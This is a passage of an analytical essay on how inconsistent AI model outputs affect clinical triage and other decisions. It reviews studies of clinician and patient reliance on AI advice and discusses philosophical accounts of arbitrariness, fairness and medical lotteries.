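When a clinician or patient makes the final decision, a change in the model's answer matters only if it changes what that person decides. Suppose the answer flips for 10% of patients, and in 60% of those cases the decision-maker would follow the model's advice either way. Then the decision flips for about 6% of patients (0.10 × 0.60) and stays the same for the other 4%.

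This assumes that people follow the model equally often in cases that flip and cases that don't. But flips are most common in borderline cases, and people may lean on advice most when they are unsure. In the invented figures below, the averages are the same, but the model flips more often and people follow it more often in borderline cases.

| Invented group | Patients | Model's answer flips | People follow the model | Decisions that flip |
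|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 800 | 2% (16) | 55% | about 9 |
| Borderline cases | 200 | 42% (84) | 80% | about 67 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% (100) | 60% | about 76 |

Now 7.6% of decisions flip instead of 6%, and almost all of them concern borderline patients.

Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow an AI's advice when they doubt their own judgement. In a small non-clinical experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people disagreed with an AI's answer 206 times, and they switched to it less often when they were confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58). A scoping review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

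The model may also perform worst on the cases where doctors most want help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. On those cases, doctors without its advice chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

A program that displays its uncertainty could weaken this pattern. In a study of breast cancer decisions, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians agreed with the AI less often when it showed a low confidence score.

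### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Counting how often a doctor's answer matches the AI's overstates the AI's influence, because some doctors would have given that answer anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated by how much in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly showed or hid the AI's suggestions in each consultation. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where it was visible and 40.4% where it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion added about 17 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance, since the adjusted confidence interval ran from −3 to 37.

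The study design closest to a real flip in a model's advice gives doctors the same case with either right or wrong advice, chosen at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial from 2025, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

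Physicians given error-free advice got the main diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points. If the errors did not affect diagnoses in the three cases with correct advice, the difference in the other three was about 37 points. Switching from right to wrong advice would then have changed whether the diagnosis was correct in roughly a third of cases, even though the physicians had trained for this and were free to ignore the advice.

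Other studies record the clinician's own answer first and then show the AI's, which allows a similar estimate. Suppose a model gives the right answer in one run and the wrong one in another, and there are only two options. A clinician who was right at first will be affected only by the wrong advice, and one who was wrong at first only by the right advice:

share of flips that change the decision = (share right at first × rate of giving up a right answer) + (share wrong at first × rate of adopting a right one)

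*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) reports both rates. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, and could then revise their own answer. Their first answers were right 70.8% of the time. They gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the model was wrong, and adopted the model's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong. The formula gives 0.708 × 0.354 + 0.292 × 0.643, or about 44%, so if 10% of the model's answers flipped, about 4.4% of decisions would flip too. This estimate is rough because the questions had more than two options and flips probably cluster in harder questions.

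How often clinicians adopt the AI's advice varies widely between settings. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* adopted right advice in only 10% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong. At those rates, a 10% flip rate in the AI's advice would change 1.0% to 1.4% of their decisions. Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of disagreements, so the same flip rate would change nearly 8% of their decisions. Professors accepted it less often (65.8%) than senior trainees did (84.0%).

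The dermatologists filtered out most of the variation, but they also lost most of the benefit of the model's advice. The ear clinicians had good reason to defer, since 95.9% of the diagnoses they accepted were right. Even clinicians who always accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice wouldn't remove the variation completely. If they were wrong at first, and the model was right in one run and wrong in the other, their final answer would change with it. With Chanda's 29.2% of wrong first answers, 2.9% of decisions would flip. The patients who drew the wrong answer would be no worse off than without the model, but worse off than identical patients who drew the right one.

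Some reassuring figures depend on the choice of denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists did this in 10% of the readings where the AI was wrong. A very accurate model does little harm through its errors even when people follow some of them.

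### Why some flips are hard to catch

A clinician can catch an error that contradicts the patient's record. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses, such as a finding that wasn't in the scan report. The cardiologists caught most of these fabrications, and cardiologists using the model made fewer errors overall. But when a model rates a patient level 3 in one run and level 2 in another, both ratings may fit the record, and the clinician sees only one.

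Supporting material can make physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. Physicians in Chanda's study kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported a wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

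The format of the model's answer may also affect how well doctors filter out its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. With a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time. With a list of five possible diagnoses, they matched the wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats, between four and seven out of 20, so some of this gap may come from the cases. Like the raw figures from Madrid, these rates include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without AI.

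Studies that ask for the clinician's own answer first may underestimate how often people follow AI in practice, where its answer may already be on the screen. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier mammogram experiment in which a supposed AI suggested a category to radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

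Clinicians could treat instability in an AI's predictions as a warning if they could see it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* looked at cases where AI support led examiners to change their minds during endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The AI's prediction had been stable in 82.2% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those that introduced one. A clinician who receives a single written answer can't see whether the model's output is stable.

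### A field experiment in college admissions

None of these studies randomly assigned people to equally accurate models in real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of that kind, run in admissions at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 cycle. The university had stopped requiring test scores, applications had risen, and its admissions officers wanted a rough signal to help them decide where to spend their time.

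The researchers trained two models on past decisions to predict who would be admitted, one using a single year of applicants and the other using two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from a past cycle, the models ranked the admitted one higher about 87% and 88% of the time. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and weren't told which model it came from.

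Applicants were not significantly more likely to be admitted when the officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, about 4.4% were admitted when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). The difference also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. If the officers had been relying on the scores, showing the higher one should have raised the admission rate, and a larger gap should have raised it more.

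The result shows that decision-makers did not follow the model mechanically, but it may still have had a modest influence on them. The confidence interval extends to an effect of about 1 percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The models also disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the scale, few of whom had much chance of admission with either score. In medicine, models tend to disagree near the line between two treatments, where a small influence could change the decision. Lee's team partly addressed this by separately analyzing applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and again found no benefit from showing the higher score.

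The experiment can't show why the scores had so little effect. The officers may have largely ignored them, or used them but sensibly discounted small differences. The officers were experienced, they had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide with no cut-off. A hospital doctor who sees a risk score beside a full patient record is in a similar position, unlike a nurse in a crowded emergency department who receives a recommended triage level. Lee and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where scores are closely tied to decisions.

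The officers could use the score to choose which applications to read first, which needn't affect who gets in. But in an emergency department, the order in which staff see patients is part of the care, and a patient can deteriorate while waiting.

### When patients are the filter

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, ordinary people had to judge the advice themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

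The models did much better without the participants. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level about as often as participants who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

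Part of the loss came from what people typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only some of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. But incomplete messages can't explain the whole gap, because each model still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations. So about 26 of the 60 points were lost before or during the model's replies, and at least 34 afterwards, when people left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Users didn't cause all of the first loss, since the models sometimes misread a message or gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia" in one case.

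People were also poor at sorting good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, but only 38.7% of the conditions on them were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to trust the chatbot because it came across like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

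Real users may even add variation. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario led to either the right level of care in all ten runs or the wrong one in all ten. Results with real people were more mixed. The trial took place in 2024, and current models may produce better questions and clearer explanations. Higher medical exam scores wouldn't show this, because the models' exam scores in the trial barely predicted how well people did with them.

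### When nobody checks

Patients who use a chatbot at home have only their own judgement to filter its answers. Sixteen percent of US adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to a figure cited in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*.

An automated queue removes even the patient's judgement. If software sorts referrals by a model's score and the clinic sees the top 20 each day, any score change that moves a patient into or out of the top 20 changes when that patient is seen. The follow rate is 100%, so a 10% flip rate flips 10% of decisions. Each flip also affects someone else, because a patient who moves into the top 20 pushes another one out.

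Some hospitals might have staff check only the cases that a program flags. This would catch false alarms but not missed cases. If the program could label the same scan suspicious in one run and normal in another, a radiologist who reads only flagged scans can correct the first label but will never see the scan if it gets the second.

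## Does an arbitrary decision wrong the patient?

When nobody filters out a model's variation, a hospital may admit one patient and send another home because of a random draw or a choice of words. Most people would call that unfair. But Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm, taken on its own, wrongs nobody unless some other right is involved. Kathleen Creel is a philosopher and Deborah Hellman a law professor. Their examples come from hiring and lending, though they think the argument applies more widely. (They do object when many institutions rely on the same flawed system, but that is a separate complaint.)

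### What "arbitrary" could mean

People who call a decision arbitrary may mean that it was unpredictable, unconstrained by any rule, or unreasonable. Creel and Hellman examine whether each kind of arbitrariness is morally wrong.

Unpredictable employers make it hard for people to plan their lives, but that alone doesn't give anyone a right to a predictable employer. If an employer advertises a list of qualifications, applicants who spend time applying may be entitled to have her use that list. If she didn't, she would wrong them by letting them down after they relied on her. Creel and Hellman aren't sure even about that. Suppose she interviews three well-qualified candidates, realises that the job needs different skills, and hires someone else. She doesn't seem to have wronged the three.

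An algorithm is a set of rules, so the complaint that no rule constrained the decision rarely applies. An applicant might still object that the rules are too complex to understand. Creel and Hellman answer that explanations are valuable for other reasons. They can expose racial bias, show a borrower how to qualify next time, or let her correct a file that wrongly lists a bankruptcy.

The remaining meaning of "arbitrary", which they consider the most plausible, is "unreasonable". A bank could refuse a loan because such loans endanger the economy, because this borrower would default and ruin her credit, or because the bank wouldn't make a profit. If the bank has a duty to protect the public or the borrower, the wrong is failing in that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing. If it has no such duty, it only needs reasons that serve its own aims, so on this analysis an arbitrary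 decision is one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly.

One mistaken refusal doesn't make the bank's method arbitrary, because every method produces some mistakes. To show that it was arbitrary, the borrower would have to show that another method would serve the bank better overall and that the bank had good evidence of this at the time. Her complaint would then be that the bank had a duty to her "to do what seems reasonably likely to be good for" the bank, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty.

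They don't think efficiency excuses everything. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her, even if race correlates with something the employer legitimately wants. So whether a decision is rational doesn't determine whether it is wrongful or harmful.

Under predictive multiplicity, a patient's diagnosis could depend on which of 50 equally accurate copies of a model the hospital installed, even though the choice of copy gives no medical reason for a different diagnosis. Yet that choice isn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because no other copy would have served the hospital better.

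### What a hospital owes its patients

A clinician owes care to the patient, whereas a bank may pursue profit. So the complaint "you should have used a better method", which sounded odd against the bank, sounds ordinary against a hospital. The patient is asking the hospital to look after her well, which it already had a duty to do.

Creel and Hellman's argument allows that an arbitrary clinical decision may wrong the patient. They limit their question to fields without specific criteria for decisions, whereas medicine has triage scales and treatment guidelines. They also accept that in criminal justice the interests at stake create "duties of accuracy". The interests at stake in a possible case of meningitis would seem to create such a duty too.

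Their exception for announced criteria also applies. Emergency departments tell people that the sickest go first, and patients accept long waits on that understanding. A company that launches a service to advise people how soon to seek care also invites them to rely on that advice, even if no clinician is involved.

Lockfisch and colleagues reply to Creel and Hellman that patients in medicine arguably do have rights that make arbitrariness matter, namely the rights to informed consent and to "consistent, evidence-based, and non-arbitrary treatment". They leave it to ethicists and lawyers to work out how far these rights extend.

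The reply is only partly convincing. Creel and Hellman deny that patients have a right to non-arbitrary treatment, so the reply needs to argue for that right rather than just list it. The right to evidence-based treatment is much less controversial, but it doesn't rule out much of the variation. Two equally accurate image-reading models trained on the same scans are supported by equally good evidence, even when they disagree about a patient.

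Lockfisch's team argues that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. Suppose that 40 of 50 such models would call a woman's lump benign, but the hospital uses one of the 10 that call it malignant. She would surely want to know this before agreeing to surgery. She would also want to know if a second pathologist was likely to disagree with the first, so the argument isn't specific to AI. If the hospital told her, she could give informed consent even though the reading would be just as unstable. The argument therefore supports a right to be told about the uncertainty, but not a right to the same result as everyone else. It also has little bearing on triage, since nurses don't ask patients to consent to a level of urgency.

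### Arbitrariness or lack of care?

If only one answer is right, a patient who gets a wrong one can complain about the care itself. If a chatbot tells a man with meningitis to rest in a dark room, he has a serious complaint, and it would be just as serious if the chatbot gave everyone with meningitis the same advice. Creel and Hellman's reasoning applies to medicine in such cases, because the duty of care explains why the patient was wronged, whether or not the advice was arbitrary.

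A hospital can make a mistake without breaching its duty of care. Creel and Hellman argue that we should judge a lender by the evidence she had, not by how things turned out, and the same seems right for a hospital. A carefully tested tool that fails one patient has harmed him, but the hospital may not have wronged him.

Inconsistency matters here because it is evidence that an answer is unreliable. If a model tells a patient to wait, and a second run would have told him to go to the emergency department, the hospital could have discovered the problem in seconds by running the model again. A nurse who got 37°C and then 39°C from the same thermometer a minute apart wouldn't simply record the first number. A hospital that never runs the model a second time, when the check is so easy and a life may depend on it, is careless. The patient's complaint is still about care, but the changing answers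 help explain why the hospital is at fault and not just unlucky.

Inconsistent answers don't imply a mistake when doctors would accept either one. One patient may go home with an appointment for the next morning while another with the same symptoms spends the night in hospital, and both have received competent care.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests that an arbitrary decision may still be wrong because, when the stakes are high enough, decision makers owe the people affected some justification, out of respect for their interests. We wouldn't tolerate a lender who tossed a coin over each application or chose borrowers by the colour of their sneakers, even if applicants could try another lender.

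Creel and Hellman could reply that this intuition needs a justification. In medicine there is often a fairly simple one, which is that the patient may prefer one of two plans even when the doctors are indifferent between them. A woman who lives alone, an hour from the hospital, may badly want to stay the night. Her situation gives the hospital a reason to choose one plan over the other, and a random draw doesn't take it into account. She can complain that nobody asked her. If she has no preference either, and the plans cost her the same, it is hard to see what she could complain about.

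### Does a language model follow a rule?

Creel and Hellman dismissed the complaint about unconstrained decisions partly because an algorithm "will produce the same result when run on the same inputs". That is true of many image classifiers, but a language model that samples its words can give different results on the same input, as the GPT-5.2 triage tool did in reruns.

Creel and Hellman anticipate part of this problem. They say an algorithm that contains some randomness is still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". If a model gives "emergency" a 70% probability every time it receives a certain message, that probability is reproducible even though the answer isn't.

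This is a weak constraint. The patient receives an answer rather than a probability. A doctor who admitted people by tossing a coin would also be following a reproducible rule ("heads, admit; tails, send home"), and if that counts as being constrained by a rule, almost any decision-maker would qualify.

For commercial chatbots, even the probabilities may change. The company can update the model, and the number of other people using the server can change the rounding in the calculations. We could call such a system reproducible only if we counted the other users' requests as part of the patient's input.

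The textbook chapter similarly assumes that software that automates existing rules applies a fixed scheme the same way every time, and so describes it as a direct response to inconsistency. A hospital that replaces a written triage protocol with a sampled language model gives up that consistency.

The mistaken assumption weakens Creel and Hellman's conclusion less than one might expect, because they also discuss decisions made for no reason at all. A person might object that denying her something important by lottery fails to take her interests seriously. Creel and Hellman answer that the decider may have a reason for using a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest method.

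That answer would suit a hospital that deliberately drew lots for a scarce drug, but not one whose triage model varies because of its temperature setting, unless the hospital chose that setting to be fair to patients, which is unlikely. Otherwise, Creel and Hellman would say that the hospital has merely adopted a method that serves its own aims badly. Those aims include caring for the patient, so the question is again whether the hospital met its duty of care.

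### Treating like cases alike

A patient might object that, whatever its rule, the hospital should treat her the same way as the person beside her with the same illness. Her objection applies the like-cases principle, that cases alike in the relevant respects should be treated alike.

Creel and Hellman think the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing new. If it requires the decider to apply its rule consistently, an algorithm normally does so (on the assumption just discussed). If it concerns the content of the rule, it repeats the complaint about inefficiency. Suppose Jane and Joe are equally good at making widgets, and an algorithm meant to find the best widget makers picks only Jane. The algorithm has treated like cases differently, but that is just another way of saying that it finds widget makers less well than it could.

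They rely here on the law professor Peter Westen, who argued in 1982 that the principle of treating like people alike is empty. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* sets out Westen's reasoning before criticising it. The principle would apply to nobody if it covered only people who are alike in every respect, and it would require the same treatment for everyone if being alike in any one respect were enough. It must therefore mean people who are alike in the respects that matter morally, and we need a standard to identify those respects. But that standard already determines how to treat each person, so the principle adds nothing.

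Suppose a rule requires sending anyone with a sudden, severe headache to the emergency department. Maria and Ruth both have one, but the triage system sends only Maria. We can tell that the system failed Ruth without knowing anything about Maria, because the rule required sending Ruth. Westen concluded that talk of equality causes confusion and that we should give it up.

Burton, also a law professor, replied that rules are just as empty by this test, because their words don't settle which cases they cover. For example, the US Constitution protects "freedom of speech". To decide whether this covers hanging a state governor in effigy, a court has to judge whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public, which the Constitution protects, or more like a crime such as hanging someone. So applying a rule involves comparing cases. Burton concluded that we should keep both rules and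 equality.

The same thing happens in triage. A rule about "sudden" headaches may not specify whether a pain that built up over ten minutes counts, and a nurse might decide by thinking of earlier patients. Burton's reply shows that comparison helps us find the right answer, but not that unequal treatment is wrong in itself. Ruth would need to show the latter to complain about more than her own missed emergency. Legal scholars were still arguing about this nearly two decades later, when Peters (2000) answered Kenneth Simons's new defence of equality.

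Westen's demand for a standard is easy to meet for equivalent queries, because medicine treats patients as alike if they have the same clinical need. His other point is harder to answer. If the standard gives one right answer, each patient can appeal to it without mentioning anyone else, and if it allows two, each patient has received an acceptable answer.

### Broome on fairness

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness gives comparison a separate role. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the theory is about claims, which are duties owed to the person who would receive some good. For example, an ill person has a claim to see a doctor, and a child has a claim to her parents' attention. Many other reasons for giving someone a good, such as the pleasure it would bring, aren't claims.

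Broome says that claims should be satisfied, and that they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness, so fairness is entirely relative. We can't tell whether a hospital treated Ruth fairly without knowing how it treated other patients. If Ruth and Maria have equally strong claims and the hospital satisfies only Maria's, it has been unfair to Ruth as well as failing to give her the care she needed.

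To apply the theory, we have to decide what people have a claim to. Piller illustrates this with the question of whether young patients should have priority over old ones for scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, but if they have a claim to medical attention when they are ill, age makes no difference.

If Maria and Ruth each have a claim to emergency care, sending only Maria is unfair. If each has a claim only to a competent assessment, and both got one, the hospital has treated them equally even though it reached different conclusions. A claim to the care itself seems more plausible for a patient who clearly needs the emergency department, but when a good doctor might equally well send the patient home, we can probably defend only a claim to competent assessment. Under Broome's theory, it would then not be unfair for a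 system to pick at random between two acceptable answers, provided the patient has no good reason to prefer one.

### Two systems that each miss 100 patients

Suppose 1,000 people have the same emergency and report the same facts, 900 in clinical terms and 100 in lay words. The emergency department has room for all of them. One triage system gives each patient a 10% chance of being told to wait, so about 100 are told to wait. Another tells all 100 patients who use lay words to wait and sends the rest to the emergency department. If 5% of those told to wait die, we would expect about five deaths with either system.

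Expected harm gives us no reason to prefer one system to the other, but the missed patients don't all have the same complaints.

| What a missed patient might say | Missed by chance | Missed because of lay words |
|---|---|---|
| "I needed emergency care and didn't get it" | True | True |
| "Others with the same emergency did get it" | True | True |
| "I never had a chance of the right answer" | False: the chance was 90% | True |
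| "Sending the same message again wouldn't have helped" | False: it would have worked nine times in ten | True |
| "The system works worse for people who write like me" | False | True |

All 200 people can complain about their care, and on Broome's view they can also complain that others with equal claims did better. Only the people who used lay words have the remaining complaints.

According to Hooker (2005), one very popular view equates fairness with the equal and impartial application of rules. Under this view, these extra complaints would not count. The system that fails lay writers would be fair because it applies the same rule to everybody, even though that rule has no medical basis.

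Creel and Hellman give a real example of this kind of consistent rule. A program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the portable scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. People with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so the program did well at the hospital where it was trained and poorly elsewhere.

The chance-based system gives all 1,000 people the same odds of being missed. On Broome's theory, equal odds are a partial form of equal treatment, which is why he thinks a lottery can be fair when there isn't enough of something for everyone. But here there is enough, because the hospital could send all 1,000 people to the emergency department. Equal odds therefore make this system less unfair than the other one, but they don't make it fair.

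The lay writers may also have a complaint about bias. If people with less education or a different first language are more likely to use lay words, the system disadvantages those groups too, whether or not anyone intended it.

A hospital could find both flaws, but it would need a different test for each. If it ran each message twice and sent the patient if either answer was "emergency", the chance-based system's misses would fall from about 100 to about 10, because both runs would miss only 10% of 10% of emergencies. It would probably also send more people who didn't need to go. Rerunning the other system would change nothing, so the hospital would have to reword the messages to find the problem.

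Once the hospital has found the problem, it knows which patients the system will fail. It could rewrite their messages in clinical terms or have a nurse read them. If it does neither and keeps using the system, it knowingly leaves an identifiable group without care it could provide. That seems worse than accepting the same number of errors when nobody can tell in advance who will suffer them, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

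### Consistency that leaves everyone worse off

Creel and Hellman point out that if a system wrongly rejects one person, the like-cases principle seems to require it to wrongly reject everyone like her too. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

Lowering a model's temperature can remove inconsistency while harming some patients and helping none. Suppose 1,000 people with the same emergency send the same message, and the model slightly favours "wait", with a logit gap of 0.15. At temperature 1, it sends about 460 of them to the emergency department. At temperature 0, it tells all 1,000 to wait, so about 460 people lose the care they needed and the other 540 are no better off.

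If the model had leaned towards "emergency" instead, the same change of setting would have sent all 1,000 people there.

On Broome's theory, telling all 1,000 people to wait is perfectly fair, since their claims are equal and equally unsatisfied. He doesn't conclude that the hospital should do it, because claims should also be satisfied and fairness is only one good among others. Piller gives the example of a doctor who can help either one patient or two others, all with equal claims. Helping nobody would be the only completely fair option, but the doctor should obviously help somebody. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome 1994) describes the same conflict in the rationing of medical care.

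Piller does find cases where people would choose to level down. Children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may prefer staying at home to a draw that a sibling might win, and two competing firms may each prefer that neither gets a public resource. They prefer this out of rivalry, and patients in an emergency department have no such reason to want each other sent home.

Other philosophers think Broome's account of fairness is itself incomplete. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, discuss Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. If he pays them 10 and 30, each gets half of what he is owed. If he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the other 20, each gets a quarter, and Broome's theory counts this as equally fair. Wintein and Heilmann disagree because they think Abram has an absolute claim, meaning a claim to the full 20 whatever happens to Benvolio.

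Wintein and Heilmann call some other claims notional. If two people have worked on a project worth 20, one for one day a week and the other for three, the fair shares are 5 and 15. Neither has a complaint about not getting the full 20, because each is owed only a share that depends on the other's contribution. On Wintein and Heilmann's theory, we should satisfy absolute claims as far as possible and individual claims in proportion to their strength, putting absolute claims first when the two aims conflict.

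Both kinds of claim exist in an emergency department. A patient's place in the queue depends on who else is waiting, so her claim to be seen early is notional. Her claim to have someone recognise her emergency is better understood as absolute, since it doesn't weaken when other people are ill. On this view, switching to temperature 0 in the example is unfair as well as harmful, because the hospital stops satisfying 460 absolute claims that it could satisfy.

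Broome's theory and Wintein and Heilmann's both imply that, if these were the only two settings, the hospital should keep the temperature at 1. The 540 people the system told to wait would still have a complaint. The hospital couldn't claim that they had described their symptoms too vaguely, because the system gave the right answer to the other 460, who sent exactly the same message. To meet the complaint, the hospital would have to send the 540 to the emergency department too.

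Real choices are rarely this simple. In the comparison by Heerschap and colleagues, the formula-based tool was perfectly consistent but under-triaged about 167 more patients in every 1,000 than the language model did. Some patients would still be better off with the formula, because it may be right about them where the language model is wrong, so choosing it wouldn't be pure levelling down. A hospital might also prefer the formula because staff can check how it works. But at those rates, a hospital that chose it only to treat like patients alike would be giving many more of them too little care.

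## When is a lottery a fair way to treat patients?

Hospitals sometimes draw lots on purpose when they don't have enough of a drug for everyone who needs it. If those draws are fair, then chance alone doesn't make a model whose answers vary unfair. A patient who objects to the model would have to show that it lacks something a fair lottery has.

### Drawing lots for scarce drugs

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a group of 35 hospitals, learned it would receive 450 doses of Evusheld, an antibody drug that helped protect people with weak immune systems from Covid-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC chose among them.

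An advisory group rejected "first come, first served" and referral by doctors, because both would probably have widened inequalities. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems and entered them all automatically. The 1,800 who lived in the most deprived neighbourhoods got two entries each. Staff who couldn't see the patients' identities ran the draw with a random number generator, and UPMC allowed no exceptions.

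With 12,634 entries for 450 doses, one entry gave a patient a chance of about 3.6%, and two gave about 7.1%. People from deprived neighbourhoods won 131 doses, compared with about 75 in simulations that gave everyone one entry. But a fair draw can't by itself make people equally able or willing to take the drug. Only 125 of the 450 winners received it, including 3 of the 41 Black winners, since many winners declined it or never answered the phone.

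UPMC had already held a lottery in 2020 for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, at 23 hospitals, according to RT Magazine. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024) show that the lottery raised the chances of essential workers and people from deprived areas by 25%, and halved the chances of patients who would probably die of another illness within a year. Patients who lost could not enter again the next day. UPMC's *Remdesivir scarce resource FAQ and Delivering Serious News* (2020) gave doctors a script for telling families about the lottery and explaining that a separate team ran it under the state's rules.

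A lottery for a gene therapy was received much worse. Zolgensma, which cost $2.1 million in the United States, treats spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that makes children lose control of their muscles. Euronews (2020) reported that its maker, Novartis, offered up to 100 free doses that year to children under two, chosen at random. The Independent's *World's most expensive drug to be given to children for free* describes a draw every two weeks, with children who weren't chosen staying in the pool.

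In SMA Europe's *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019), patient groups objected that a "blind draw" would replace proper clinical assessment and make thousands of babies compete for a life-saving treatment. AveXis (2020), the Novartis subsidiary running the programme, replied that it should not rank one child's life or likely benefit above another's. It apologised for rushing the launch and limited entry to children with no other suitable treatment available, but it kept the draw. The new rule addressed the strongest part of the complaint, because a child with no alternative had a stronger claim than one who could get another drug. Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program* reported that the criticism came largely from Europe, while countries in Latin America and Asia were more receptive.

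Medical lotteries are also unpopular with the wider public. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Some people read that the clinic would draw lots, and they rated this 37 out of 100 on average. Others read that an expert committee would decide, and their average rating was 61. The committee was rated higher in every country. However, people who read about the committee were also told that the experts would see the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most, so the committee may have been preferred because people thought some nurses had stronger claims than others.

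### Why draw lots at all?

The 2020 article *An Ethical Framework for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Medications for COVID-19* calls random allocation the fairest way to share a very scarce drug among eligible patients. Philosophers disagree about what makes random allocation fair.

Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the hospital can't satisfy both, but it can draw lots to give each an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". The chance has to be real, because a patient whose winning was "never on the cards" can still complain. If one claim is slightly stronger, that patient should get slightly better odds, not the kidney outright.

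But the fair procedure isn't always the right one. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that a rescuer who can save either five people or one should save the five, even though only a coin toss would be fair.

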